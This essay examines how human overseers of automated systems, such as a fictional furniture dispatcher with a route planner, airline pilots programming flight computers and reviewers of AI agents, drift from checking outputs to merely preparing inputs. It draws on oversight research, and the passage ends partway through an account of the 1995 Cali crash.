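# When human operators prepare inputs for an automated system instead of checking its outputs

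## What an overseer does

An overseer watches what an automated system produces and steps in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and that needs at least one person to monitor the system and intervene. People do this job in cockpits, banks and hospitals, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require it for high-risk uses. But some overseers end up spending their time putting information into the form the system accepts, while its outputs go out largely unchanged.

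### A dispatcher and a route planner

In an invented example of this change, a furniture company runs thirty delivery vans from one depot. Five years ago it bought a route planner, a program that takes the next day's orders, each with an address, a time window and an estimated unloading time. The program searches for the set of routes with the lowest total of wages, fuel and a penalty for every minute a van arrives outside a customer's window. The company kept its dispatcher, who had drawn up the routes by hand until then, and told her to check the planner's schedules before the drivers got them.

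In the first year she corrected something nearly every evening. She knew that the lane behind the hospital was too narrow for the big vans, that the ferry did not run in high wind, and that one customer's "third floor" meant four flights of stairs. The planner had none of this in its data. She moved stops between vans, which raised the total cost on the screen a little but got the furniture delivered.

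Then the number of orders grew, and the planner rejected more of them. It would not run with an address it could not place on the map, or with a time window such as "after the school run". The dispatcher knew the customers, so she corrected these entries. This took an hour a day at first, then three, then all day. She still presses the button that releases the schedules at six o'clock, usually a few minutes after the planner has finished. Her job title and the line in her contract about checking routes have not changed.

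The planner is an *optimizer*, a system that takes inputs and searches for the output that scores best on a set objective. In the first year the dispatcher was an *overseer*, a person who compares a system's outputs with something outside the system and can change or stop them. Now she is a *translator*, a person who puts facts, wishes or cases into the form an optimizer accepts, or passes on its outputs, without an effective check on those outputs. Her role changed through *drift*, the gradual move of a person's time, skill and influence from checking outputs to preparing inputs while the job title and formal duty stay the same.

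In the first year, the dispatcher performed an *output check*. She compared the schedule with *independent information*, meaning knowledge of the case that she did not get through the planner, while she could still change the result. Looking over the routes on the planner's own map would not qualify, because that map shows the hospital lane as an ordinary road. Checking the cost total would not qualify either, because it only measures how well the schedule fits the inputs. A schedule can have the lowest possible cost for the data in the machine and still send a van to a locked gate. When the dispatcher moved a stop, she made an *override*, a human decision that replaces the system's output. If the planner really had found the cheapest schedule, every override would look like a loss on the planner's own measure.

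### Supervisory control

Engineers call the dispatcher's original job supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, eds., 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, gives a strict and a broader definition of the term. Under the strict definition, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop by sensing, acting and sensing the effect without waiting for the person. The broader definition also covers a computer that turns a general command into detailed actions without immediate feedback. The route planner meets only the broader definition as long as it just draws up tomorrow's routes. It would meet the strict one if it also redirected vans during the day based on their satellite positions.

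In every form of supervisory control the editors found the same cycle of five steps.

| Step | Meaning in Sheridan and Hennessy | Dispatcher, first year | Dispatcher now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Deciding what the computer should do, and when to shut it down | Sets the number of vans and the penalty for lateness | Keeps last month's settings |
| Instructing | Programming those plans into the computer | Loads the orders and repairs a few | Repairs orders all day |
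| Monitoring | Watching normal operation and adjusting settings | Reads each schedule against what she knows | Sees whether the run has finished |
| Intervening | Breaking into the automatic process to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency | Moves stops, holds back a route | Restarts the planner when a bad entry halts it |
| Learning | Drawing on experience to plan better | Hears from drivers, lengthens unloading times | Remembers which spellings the planner accepts |

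Instructing the machine is the second of an overseer's five steps, so preparing inputs is not in itself a sign of failure. A supervisor who never instructed the machine would have nothing to supervise. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), programmers who direct AI agents (AI models that carry out many steps with tools toward a goal) likewise described their oversight as starting before the first prompt and continuing while they and the agent revised its plan. The depot has lost the balance among the five steps.

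That loss is greater than the hours alone suggest, because each step informs others. Sheridan and Hennessy's cycle has a very short feedback loop within monitoring, a longer one between intervening and instructing, and the longest between learning and planning. Once the dispatcher stops reading schedules, she has no grounds to intervene in them, and without intervening she learns little about where the planner goes wrong. Almost all the messages she now gets from it are about entries it has rejected. A bad schedule built from acceptable entries produces no message, so she hears of it only if a customer calls.

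The term "supervisory control" comes from a comparison with an office. A boss gives general directives, and the staff translate them into detailed actions and then summarize the results for the boss. At the depot, the human translates for the machine instead.

The share of time a person spends on inputs is not enough to show whether she is an overseer. A dispatcher who spent seven hours on addresses and one hour actually comparing routes with what the drivers had told her would still be an overseer, though perhaps a stretched one. Gaube and colleagues distinguish a *task layer*, where people and the AI system do the work, from an *oversight layer*, where people monitor that work and intervene in it. One person can have a role in each layer. For example, a radiologist may use a diagnostic program and also override its mistakes. The dispatcher had a role in both layers from the start, but her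 hours have moved from the oversight layer into the task layer. A staff list that records names but not roles will show an overseer at the depot for as long as she works there, even if she no longer does any oversight.

### Which stages the machine takes over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the functions that a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate each to a different degree. They also argue that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and can require new coordination from the operator.

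At the depot, the first stage is still largely manual, with the dispatcher turning whatever customers write into entries. The planner handles the second stage by estimating travel times and the third by assigning stops to vans. In the fourth, the software sends the routes to the drivers' phones once the dispatcher has pressed the button. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) describes the strategy that produces this pattern. Under this strategy, designers automate every task they can, and the user's role becomes whatever was too hard or too expensive to automate. The dispatcher's present job arose this way from the tasks the planner could not do, without anyone designing it.

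The move away from the third stage matters because a machine that makes decisions, rather than only producing estimates, must assume something about costs and values. Hornbæk and colleagues make this point, and route planning is one of their examples. The penalty for a late minute is such an assumption, since it sets how much of a customer's waiting is worth a litre of diesel. In her first year, the dispatcher could see how that trade-off affected particular people and overrule it. Now she mostly supplies the data the planner applies it to.

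The same chapter reprints a scale of ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides and acts without the human. At level five the computer acts if the person approves; at level six the person has a limited time to veto; at level seven the computer acts and then informs the person. The depot has been at level five all along, since no schedule goes out without the dispatcher's approval. The scale sorts systems by who has authority over the decision, and drift does not change that, so an inspector who read only the planner's specification would find no difference.

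### Conditions for effective oversight

Authority is one of several things an overseer needs. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

*Causal power* means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or to its effects. Mere observers lack it, as do people with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or the chance to object in a workplace that disregards objections by default. An unattractive option is still real, even if using it would halt a whole production line. The dispatcher has causal power until six o'clock. If she repairs the last address at two minutes to six, she has two minutes left to use it.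 Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the things that can remove causal power in extreme cases.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about the situation to decide what to do. This includes what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what they would bring about. In the first year, the dispatcher learned much of this from drivers who stopped at her desk. Drivers now type their remarks into a phone app, and she has no time to read them, so she does not know that the bridge by the mill closed in March. She could still hold back the schedule that sends drivers across it, but she does not know that she should.

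A person has *self-control* in this sense if they can choose any course of action open to them and follow it through. They can lose it through lack of sleep, or through a monitoring job so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders. The dispatcher's work isn't dull, but a queue of two hundred rejected orders may leave her with as little attention for the schedules as boredom would.

*Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts, which arise when the person who oversees a system also relies on it to do another job. If the dispatcher's manager judges her by the number of orders that go through, holding back a route counts against her. Checking can also wear down motivation, whereas repairing an address produces a finished piece of work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas,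 Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science twenty minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, about fifteen seconds each. Many tried to check every one and found the approach ineffective and frustrating.

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as the first three conditions together, so for them an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. By this definition, if the dispatcher at the depot no longer knows enough to judge the routes, she is not morally responsible for the van at the closed bridge, although she released the schedule. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of arrangement an illusion of human control, because the person is formally responsible but lacks the means to prevent harm. The definition depends only on whether the dispatcher has the knowledge, not on how she lost it, so it does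 not address the objection that she ought to have kept up with the drivers.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately chose the vague words "sufficient" and "fitting" because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts of knowledge and power. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so their conditions do not identify the day the dispatcher stopped being an overseer. More practical lists help a little. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) includes time to act before the harm occurs and a manageable span of supervision. Checking thirty schedules in a few minutes may never have met either requirement.

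### Automation bias and the out-of-the-loop problem

Two well-studied failures resemble drift and often accompany it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion, or to miss what the system did not flag, despite contrary evidence. Sterz and colleagues use a definition in which people treat the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias is most likely with a reliable system, because it is reasonable to pay such a system less attention, and a long period without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. A biased dispatcher opens the schedule, sees a big van in the hospital lane and concludes that the planner must be right, whereas a dispatcher who has drifted does not open the schedule at all. Inattentive approval is closer to the bias than to drift. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026)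 describes how users of AI agents may keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to what needs their judgment. A translator may pay close attention, but only to addresses. Training her to distrust the planner would probably do little good while the addresses still fill her day.

The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that operators who leave the work to automation lose the ability to notice a failure and take over. The loss is partly immediate, because people who are not acting lose track of what the system is doing, and partly gradual, because over years they forget how to do the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted this forgetting among the "ironies of automation". The *Automation* chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard holds that users cannot stay aware of a system's state passively, and that less active involvement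 may slow their responses in an emergency. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and argues that overseeing itself degrades the capacities it requires. The dispatcher fits this picture only in part. The aviation standard calls for an active role with relevant and meaningful tasks, and she is active all day and handles a large share of the orders herself. But the skill she practises is repairing entries, and she has not drawn up a route by hand for years. If the planner failed one morning, she could tell the drivers exactly where each customer lives but would struggle to say who should go where, and in what order.

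## When setting the inputs is control and when it is only translation

Read literally, the definition of a translator includes people who have a great deal of control over the result. Suppose a parliament passes a law that fixes how a computer ranks applicants for social housing, with set numbers of points for each child and each year on the waiting list. The members of parliament count as translators because they have put their wishes into a form that a program accepts and will never look at a ranking, yet they have more power than anyone else over who gets a flat. The clerk at the housing office who types in an applicant's date of birth also supplies an input and never checks a ranking, but she has almost no power over the result.

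### Four questions

Let *S*(*x*; *w*, *d*) be the score an optimizer gives to a possible output *x*, where the weights *w* settle what counts as a good result and *d* is the facts of the case. A person can therefore affect the outcome through the weights, through the facts, or by stepping in after the program has finished. Four questions cover these three possibilities.

1. Who chose the objective?
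2. Can the person predict what a change of input does to the output?
3. Does the person judge an input by its truth, or by whether the system accepts it?
4. Can the person refuse the result?

The most obvious difference between Parliament and the clerk is that Parliament chose the weights. But choosing a setting takes more than being able to change it. A depot manager who inherits a penalty for late deliveries and never thinks about it has not chosen it in any useful sense.

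Choosing the weights gives little control to someone who cannot predict their effects. If the housing formula awards ten points per child and ignores the number of rooms, a family of seven may come top of the list for a one-room flat, even though no member of parliament wanted that result. The prediction needn't be exact. Someone who knows that a higher lateness penalty means fewer late vans but more diesel can use the penalty to control that trade-off.

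An operator who can predict the output but cannot choose the input has just as little control. A pensions clerk may know that an earlier birthday would bring the first payment forward by a month, but if she is honest and the applicant was born in April, she types April. Her honesty still matters for oversight, because she can compare the age on the screen with the birth certificate in front of her and see when it is wrong. A clerk who types whatever the entry screen accepts no longer uses the certificate as a check, and she gains no influence over the result because the screen tests only the format. If she starts choosing entries for the results they produce, she gains control, but it is unofficial and makes the record false.

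The fourth place to look is the end of the process. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) describes a clerk at a motor vehicle office who turns a driver away because the insurance card is on a phone, not on paper. The driver pleads because the clerk is human, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception. The paper quotes European guidelines that require oversight by someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision". The overseer needs both, because a person with authority but no grounds for using it can only refuse at random. This is why Sterz and colleagues list knowledge of the situation alongside causal power.

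British data protection law makes a similar distinction. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. This distinction is easy to miss in practice. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports the regulator's finding that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

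A person controls the system if they chose its objective and can predict the effects of that choice, even if they never see a single case. A person oversees the system if they can refuse a result based on independent information, even if someone else set every input. A translator, such as the depot's dispatcher now, can do neither. The dispatcher keeps last month's settings, knows which spellings the planner accepts but not how they affect the routes, and has two minutes to refuse a schedule. The question about truth does not decide a case by itself, but it is a useful early sign, because someone who has stopped comparing inputs with the world has probably stopped comparing outputs with it too.

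People can control a rule while nobody oversees how it is applied to a particular case. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues count a human as "in the loop" only if that person has meaningful discretion in particular cases, so they deliberately exclude coding and product design. By that standard, nobody is in the loop for the family of seven, although parliament wrote the formula.

### A specification, a medical form and a reworded prompt

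A specification is a precise description of what a program must do, which another programmer or an AI model then turns into code. The programmer who writes one seems to be in parliament's position, since she states the objective. Suppose she wants a program to sort a list of numbers, and she specifies that the output must be a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because she forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each as many times as before. She chose the objective but failed to predict its effect. Her control depends on whether she can catch the mistake by running the program on a list she has sorted herself.

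Her position is weaker if a customer set the objective and she rewrites the customer's wishes until the software tool stops reporting errors. The tool can check that her text is well formed, but not that it matches what the customer meant. If she then delivers the program untested, she is a translator, though a highly skilled one.

Medicine involves a lot of skilled translation. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) mentions a physician who turns a patient's ambiguous account of symptoms into formal terms for an algorithm. Suppose a patient's chest feels tight on the stairs, and the form has one code for chest pain and another for shortness of breath. The doctor did not choose the program's objective and may or may not be able to predict what each code leads to, so she picks the code closest to the truth. This suggests translation, but it also matters whether she can overrule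 the program, which depends on where the form goes. If it goes to a diagnostic program, she can ignore the suggestion and examine the patient again. If it goes to an insurer's program that decides whether to pay for a scan, she may have no say over the answer. Watching her fill in the form would therefore not show whether she is an overseer or a translator.

The form may have no field for some of what the doctor knows. In another example from Crootof and colleagues, a program estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Coding the symptoms carefully won't correct that estimate, so the doctor has to question the result itself.

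Someone who rewords a prompt until a language model's answer looks right is a harder case, because she constantly rejects results. She did not choose the developer's training objective, and she keeps trying new wordings because she can seldom predict what they will do. Rejecting results is not enough to make her an overseer, because it also matters how she recognises a right answer.

Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, *a* the chance that a wrong answer looks right to her, and *b* the chance that a right one does. If each rewording produces an independent answer, the chance that the answer she accepts is wrong is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). Suppose 30 per cent of the answers are wrong. If right and wrong answers look equally good to her, the one she accepts is still wrong 30 per cent of the time, however many she rejected first. If she recognises every right answer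 but is fooled by half the wrong ones, the figure falls to about 18 per cent. But if she began with a mistaken expectation, so that half the wrong answers and only a tenth of the right ones look right to her, it rises to 68 per cent, and she would have done better to take the first answer.

The operator is overseeing the system if she has a reliable record to compare its answers against; otherwise, she is searching for wording that produces what she already believed.

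### Nine roles for a human in the loop

An organisation may have good reasons to employ someone who only translates inputs for the system. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might want a person working alongside an algorithm to play, and they stress that one person often plays several at once. Some of these roles require real power over the result, while others require little more than being present.

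| Role | Why the person is there | Can a translator fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix factual errors, fit a result to an unusual case, or counter bias | No, it requires the power to change the result |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it fails | Only with the skill and authority to do so |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for a decision | Only with insight into how the system reached it |
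| Dignitary | To treat the people affected as people | Partly, if human contact alone is enough |
| Accountability | To bear legal or moral responsibility | Yes, though perhaps unfairly |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about the risks | Yes |
| Friction | To slow the system down | Yes |
| Warm body | To preserve a human job | Yes |
| Interface | To link the system with its users | Yes, this is translation itself |

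The last column applies the definition of a translator to their list. Five of the nine roles are open to someone with no effective check on the outputs, so a translator may satisfy a rule that simply requires "a human in the loop." Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop now play stand-in roles. They want lawmakers to specify which role they mean, because different roles need different powers. Correcting errors requires the power to change the result, while explaining the result requires only insight into the decision.

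They call the interface role "something of an edge case", since a person who only enters information or reports results may not be in the loop at all. Their other examples are a tax adviser and a customer service representative, who enter information into a specialised program for someone else and explain its jargon. Keeping such a person is sometimes easier, cheaper or faster than building an interface the public can use. This is fine as long as everyone knows that the adviser is not checking the program. The depot's contract describes the dispatcher's role as corrective, but the dispatcher spends the day doing interface work.

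The list of purposes can also explain why that mismatch lasts. Crootof and colleagues observe that professions often argue that humans catch errors when part of their aim is to protect jobs. The depot's managers, the dispatcher and an insurer might each have a reason to keep saying that she checks the routes. But the list only classifies purposes, and the stated purpose of a role is poor evidence of what the person in it can do at two minutes to six.

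### Counting the points where a person can change the computation

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents a more formal scheme, based on the oracle machine from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. In this scheme the oracle is a person, who may be mistaken, tired or inconsistent.

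A pause counts as a *real query* only if different answers lead the computation down different branches, and those branches do not all have the same possible outputs. The second condition excludes sham consultation, in which the possible outputs are the same whatever the answer. Permission to halt the machine is not a real query either. Chiodo and colleagues then distinguish three kinds of arrangement.

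- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. The person can let the machine finish or stop it, and otherwise the output depends only on the program and its starting data. Mathematically, the machine computes a total function, meaning that it has a definite output for every input regardless of the person.
- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one real query, at the very end, and the person's answer becomes the output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, a way of solving one problem by turning it into a single question about another.
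- In *involved interaction* there are several real queries, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which a program may keep asking questions and use each answer to choose the next.

The paper's example is a route planner for a car. If the driver types in an origin and a destination and gets one route to accept or reject, the driver's role is trivial monitoring. The typing only states the problem, so it does not count as input to the computation. If the planner offers several routes, the driver's choice is an endpoint action. If the driver writes "I want to visit my sibling", and the program bases each new question on the last reply and may end up suggesting the train, the interaction is involved.

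Chiodo and colleagues' scheme gives a precise version of what went wrong at the depot. Under it, the hours the dispatcher spends on addresses before the planner runs don't count, and a button that can only release or block the schedule adds no real query. The scheme also fills a gap in the four questions, which cover whether a person can predict the effect of a change but not whether the change has any effect. This can be hard to tell, because whether a question matters depends on the rest of the computation. Suppose a machine is trying to find the sum of two unknown whole numbers. Learning that the first is even does not narrow down the sum, but learning afterwards that the second is also even does, because the sum must then be even.

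However, the scheme handles translation poorly in two ways. First, like the ten-level scale of automation, it does not capture drift. If the planner let the dispatcher move stops at the end, the arrangement would count as an endpoint action even on days when she moved none. Second, if the planner repeatedly stopped mid-run for her to correct an address, her corrections could change the possible routes. They could then count as real queries and make her work look like involved interaction, even though she would be making the same repairs as before, with no better idea of how they affected the schedule.

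Chiodo and colleagues classify back-and-forth prompting of a language model as involved interaction, which they consider to have the greatest potential for safety. They argue that each query exposes an intermediate step and gives the person another chance to bring in human values or notice a problem. This argument is fair if the person understands the steps. But the number of exchanges doesn't indicate control when someone is rewording a prompt to get the answer she expects, and Chiodo and colleagues warn that a large amount of interaction can hide superficial engagement. They therefore pair their classification with a separate list of failures in the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and the outside circumstances.

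### Failures that can occur without translation

A person who prepares no inputs can still fall into *reflexive approval*, the inattentive kind that resembles automation bias. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to identify fraud, and Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later found 93 per cent of its fully automated findings to be wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 per cent were still wrong. Careful checking would be unlikely to produce so many false accusations, though the figures don't show how the reviewers worked, and they may have checked carefully against bad records. Approving a finding requires no data entry, so a better form might give a translator time to look at the outputs but would not help a reviewer who approves reflexively.

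*Loss of skill* can affect someone who neither enters data nor approves anything. For example, a metro driver whose trains brake themselves watches the platforms and closes the doors, and after ten years she may no longer be able to stop a train at the mark by hand. Practice in manual braking would restore the skill. A translator may still have all her old skills but lack the time or authority to use them on the outputs.

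*Hidden data labour* is human work behind a service that looks automatic. *Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019) describes how companies pass tasks their software cannot finish to online workers, who are often paid by the task. In one example, an Uber driver in Chicago has shaved off his beard, and the software can't match his new photograph to the old one. Ayesha, an imagined worker in Hyderabad, has to compare the two before a timer runs out. She recognises the eyes and dimples and clicks "okay", and he can pick up his passenger. Gray and Suri estimate that there are about 13,000 such checks a day, or one for every hundred Uber pickups in the United States.

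Ayesha's work is invisible and insecure, but it is not translation, because her own judgement of the faces settles the case. This is so even though the photographs reach her through the platform and she has little independent information. Another of their workers, Justin, comes closer to translation. He labels pictures of couches so that an image search can learn what a "camelback couch" looks like. We can infer very little about workers' influence from the fact that they are hidden. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention food delivery robots on a Californian campus that seemed to drive themselves, while workers in Colombia steered them all day by sending directions every five to ten seconds.

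A *moral crumple zone*, as Elish (2019) uses the term in *Moral Crumple Zones*, is a person who takes the moral and legal responsibility when a complex system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, but here the human takes the damage and the technology's reputation is protected. Crootof and colleagues distinguish this from a "liability sponge", a person who takes on liability whether or not this shields anyone else.

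One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. They were relying on a misleading gauge, and the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had overridden the machine, which a translator cannot effectively do.

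The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is an even clearer example, and it involved no translation. The woman at the wheel had no data to prepare; her job was to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and take over if necessary. Chiodo and colleagues recount that the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, and gave its first warning with 0.2 seconds left. The driver was not blameless, since she had been looking down, allegedly at her phone. But criminal and civil liability fell on her even though the software had no way to classify a jaywalking pedestrian and investigators found a poor safety culture at the company.

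A translator can end up in the same position. If a van from the depot goes through the barrier at the closed bridge, the release record will show the dispatcher's name. But she was also a translator on all the evenings when nothing happened and nobody had reason to look for someone to blame.

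## Pilots who program the flight computer

Early jet airliners had three to five people on the flight deck, and modern ones have two. De Winter writes in *Workload management in a 2-man flight deck* that a few keystrokes on a flight management system have replaced the navigator's knowledge and skills. This computer works out a route, speeds and a descent path within limits the pilots type in, and can then fly the aircraft accordingly. The pilots supply waypoints and altitudes much as the dispatcher supplies addresses and time windows. But they also have the controls in front of them and a colleague to check their entries, and their own safety depends on the result. If preparing inputs can displace checking in a cockpit, it can probably do so almost anywhere.

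### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of what automation leaves for people to do. It is mostly about chemical plants and other process industries. Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to remove them. But the designer also makes mistakes, and the operators keep whatever tasks the designer could not automate, usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

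Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and then corrects. After years of only watching, the expert may perform like a novice, and so may a doctor who has long relied on diagnostic software. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, and controlling the process then takes more skill than usual. Finding the fault requires an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

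Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge notes that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". An operator who does this is a translator in the simplest sense, copying numbers from one place to another.

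Bainbridge's last step is that even an operator who pays full attention cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because it decides faster than a person can and takes more variables into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whether the operator should overrule it. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

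That conclusion is too strong for many systems, because people can usefully check a result without repeating the computation. The dispatcher could never have worked out the cheapest set of routes, but in her first year she could see when a route sent a big van down the hospital lane. Similarly, a pilot can notice that an aircraft is turning away from its destination without calculating the most economical descent.

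Pilots programming a computer are busy, unlike the operators Bainbridge describes, who monitor automation and are mostly bored, but one of her remarks still applies to them. She notes that people who control a machine by hand usually see the results within seconds and correct their own errors. When they set up automatic equipment, they make the same kinds of error but may get too little feedback to notice. A pilot who turns the wrong way by hand sees the horizon tilt at once, but a wrong altitude typed during the cruise may have no effect for an hour.

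### Typing at the busiest time

Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami, followed crews at two US airlines for three years as they flew the Boeing 757, which has a "glass cockpit" with computer screens in place of dials. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports that the crews were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload and errors. His conference summary, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, reports that the new cockpits required less physical work but more planning, choosing between options and monitoring. Pilots also had less time to look outside near airports, where other traffic is densest.

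Wiener called this pattern "clumsy automation". The computer saves work during the cruise, when the pilots have little to do anyway. It adds work during the climb and descent, because a controller may change the altitude or runway at short notice and a pilot has to enter the change.

*Transition to Glass* (Wiener, Chute and Moses, 1999) reproduces a pilot's report to NASA's incident reporting system. A controller had told the crew to cross a point ten miles east of a radio beacon at 24,000 feet. The pilot started down and mistakenly set the target altitude to 10,000 feet. Both pilots then looked down to program the descent path, so neither was watching the altimeter in front of them. When the controller asked for their altitude, they looked up and saw they were passing 22,000 feet. No other aircraft was in the way.

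The evidence that computers increase the total workload is weaker. Wiener and colleagues found pilots evenly divided on the question. They also describe a simulator experiment in which crews flew the same scenario in an older DC-9 or its computerised successor, the MD-88. The MD-88 crews reported a slightly higher workload, but their errors were no more serious. These averages could hide a shift of work from quiet to busy periods, so they do not rule out clumsy automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped one airline from flying the short leg between Fort Worth and Houston because it was worried about workload. A DC-9 pilot wrote to a trade magazine that he could program his own aircraft for that trip in ten seconds.

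### Surprised by the mode

In a computerised cockpit, the same setting can have different effects in different *modes*, which are ways of flying that the pilot selects, such as holding a heading or following the programmed descent. Some modes change without a command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or is about to fly too slowly. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) used a survey, observations of training and an experiment to study how well pilots kept track of these changes.

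The survey went to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds of these agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 per cent said they did not understand some modes or features. Pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to answer, so the incidents the pilots described are probably more informative than these percentages.

One crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000 but had not updated the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. Once the pilots had worked out why and started down, the computer made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet a minute to regain its path. Another 54 reports concerned entries that the computer had rejected, mostly because the airline was using three slightly different versions of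 the software. The "Invalid Entry" message did not show which format would work. It often appeared when the pilots were short of time, and some flew through their assigned altitude while dealing with it. The dispatcher has the same trouble entering "after the school run", but she can deal with it while her vans are still parked.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft. The pilots soon picked up "recipes" for standard tasks, but late in their training many still could not explain how the system worked as a whole.

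Twenty pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience with the aircraft, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse in unusual situations. When the experimenters asked how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots, sixteen pilots left out disconnecting the automatic throttle, which would have pushed the power back up. One of the four who included it knew it only as standard procedure. Later, the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway failed. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display where the indicator had disappeared.

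Some pilots also treated data entry as the whole job. They entered a new target without switching on a mode that would use it, then wondered why the aircraft did not respond. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with only two of the fourteen experienced pilots, who did it once each. Experience also taught pilots when not to program the computer. For a task soon after take-off, 93 per cent of the experienced group preferred the simple panel of knobs and buttons, while most of the trainees chose the computer.

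The experiment shows that pilots can operate a system competently for years without learning where their understanding of it is wrong. One of them said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." But the experiment scored answers to questions rather than measuring accident rates, and it had no comparison group in older cockpits.

Hutchins, Holder and Hayward (1999), in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, repeated part of Wiener's survey at another airline and received 562 usable replies. The answers closely matched his from a decade earlier, although these pilots had more than twice as much experience in automated aircraft. In response to a new question about whether they always checked the display that shows the active mode, several admitted that they did not and wrote in the margin that they knew they should.

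### Flight 965

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, hit a mountain while descending towards Cali, Colombia. All but four of the 163 people on board died, according to SKYbrary's *B752, vicinity Cali Colombia, 1995*. Aeronautica Civil's *AA965 Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official investigation, describes two entries in the flight computer that left the crew unsure where they were.

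The controller expected the aircraft to fly to Cali via Tulua, a radio beacon to the north that marked the start of the approach. The captain thought they could fly directly to Cali and entered that route. The computer then removed every waypoint between the aircraft and Cali from the display, including Tulua. Aviation Safety Network lists this automatic removal among the factors that contributed to the crash.

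The crew had planned to fly past the airport and land from the south. About five minutes before the crash, the controller offered them a straight-in landing from the north. They were running late and accepted. They now had to descend faster, find another chart and program a new approach while flying down a valley between high mountains.

The new approach led to Rozo, a beacon near the airport marked R on the chart, and one of the pilots entered R. But in the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá about 130 miles away. To select Rozo, the pilot needed to type the full name. When he confirmed the entry, the autopilot turned the aircraft left, towards the mountains, as it continued to descend.

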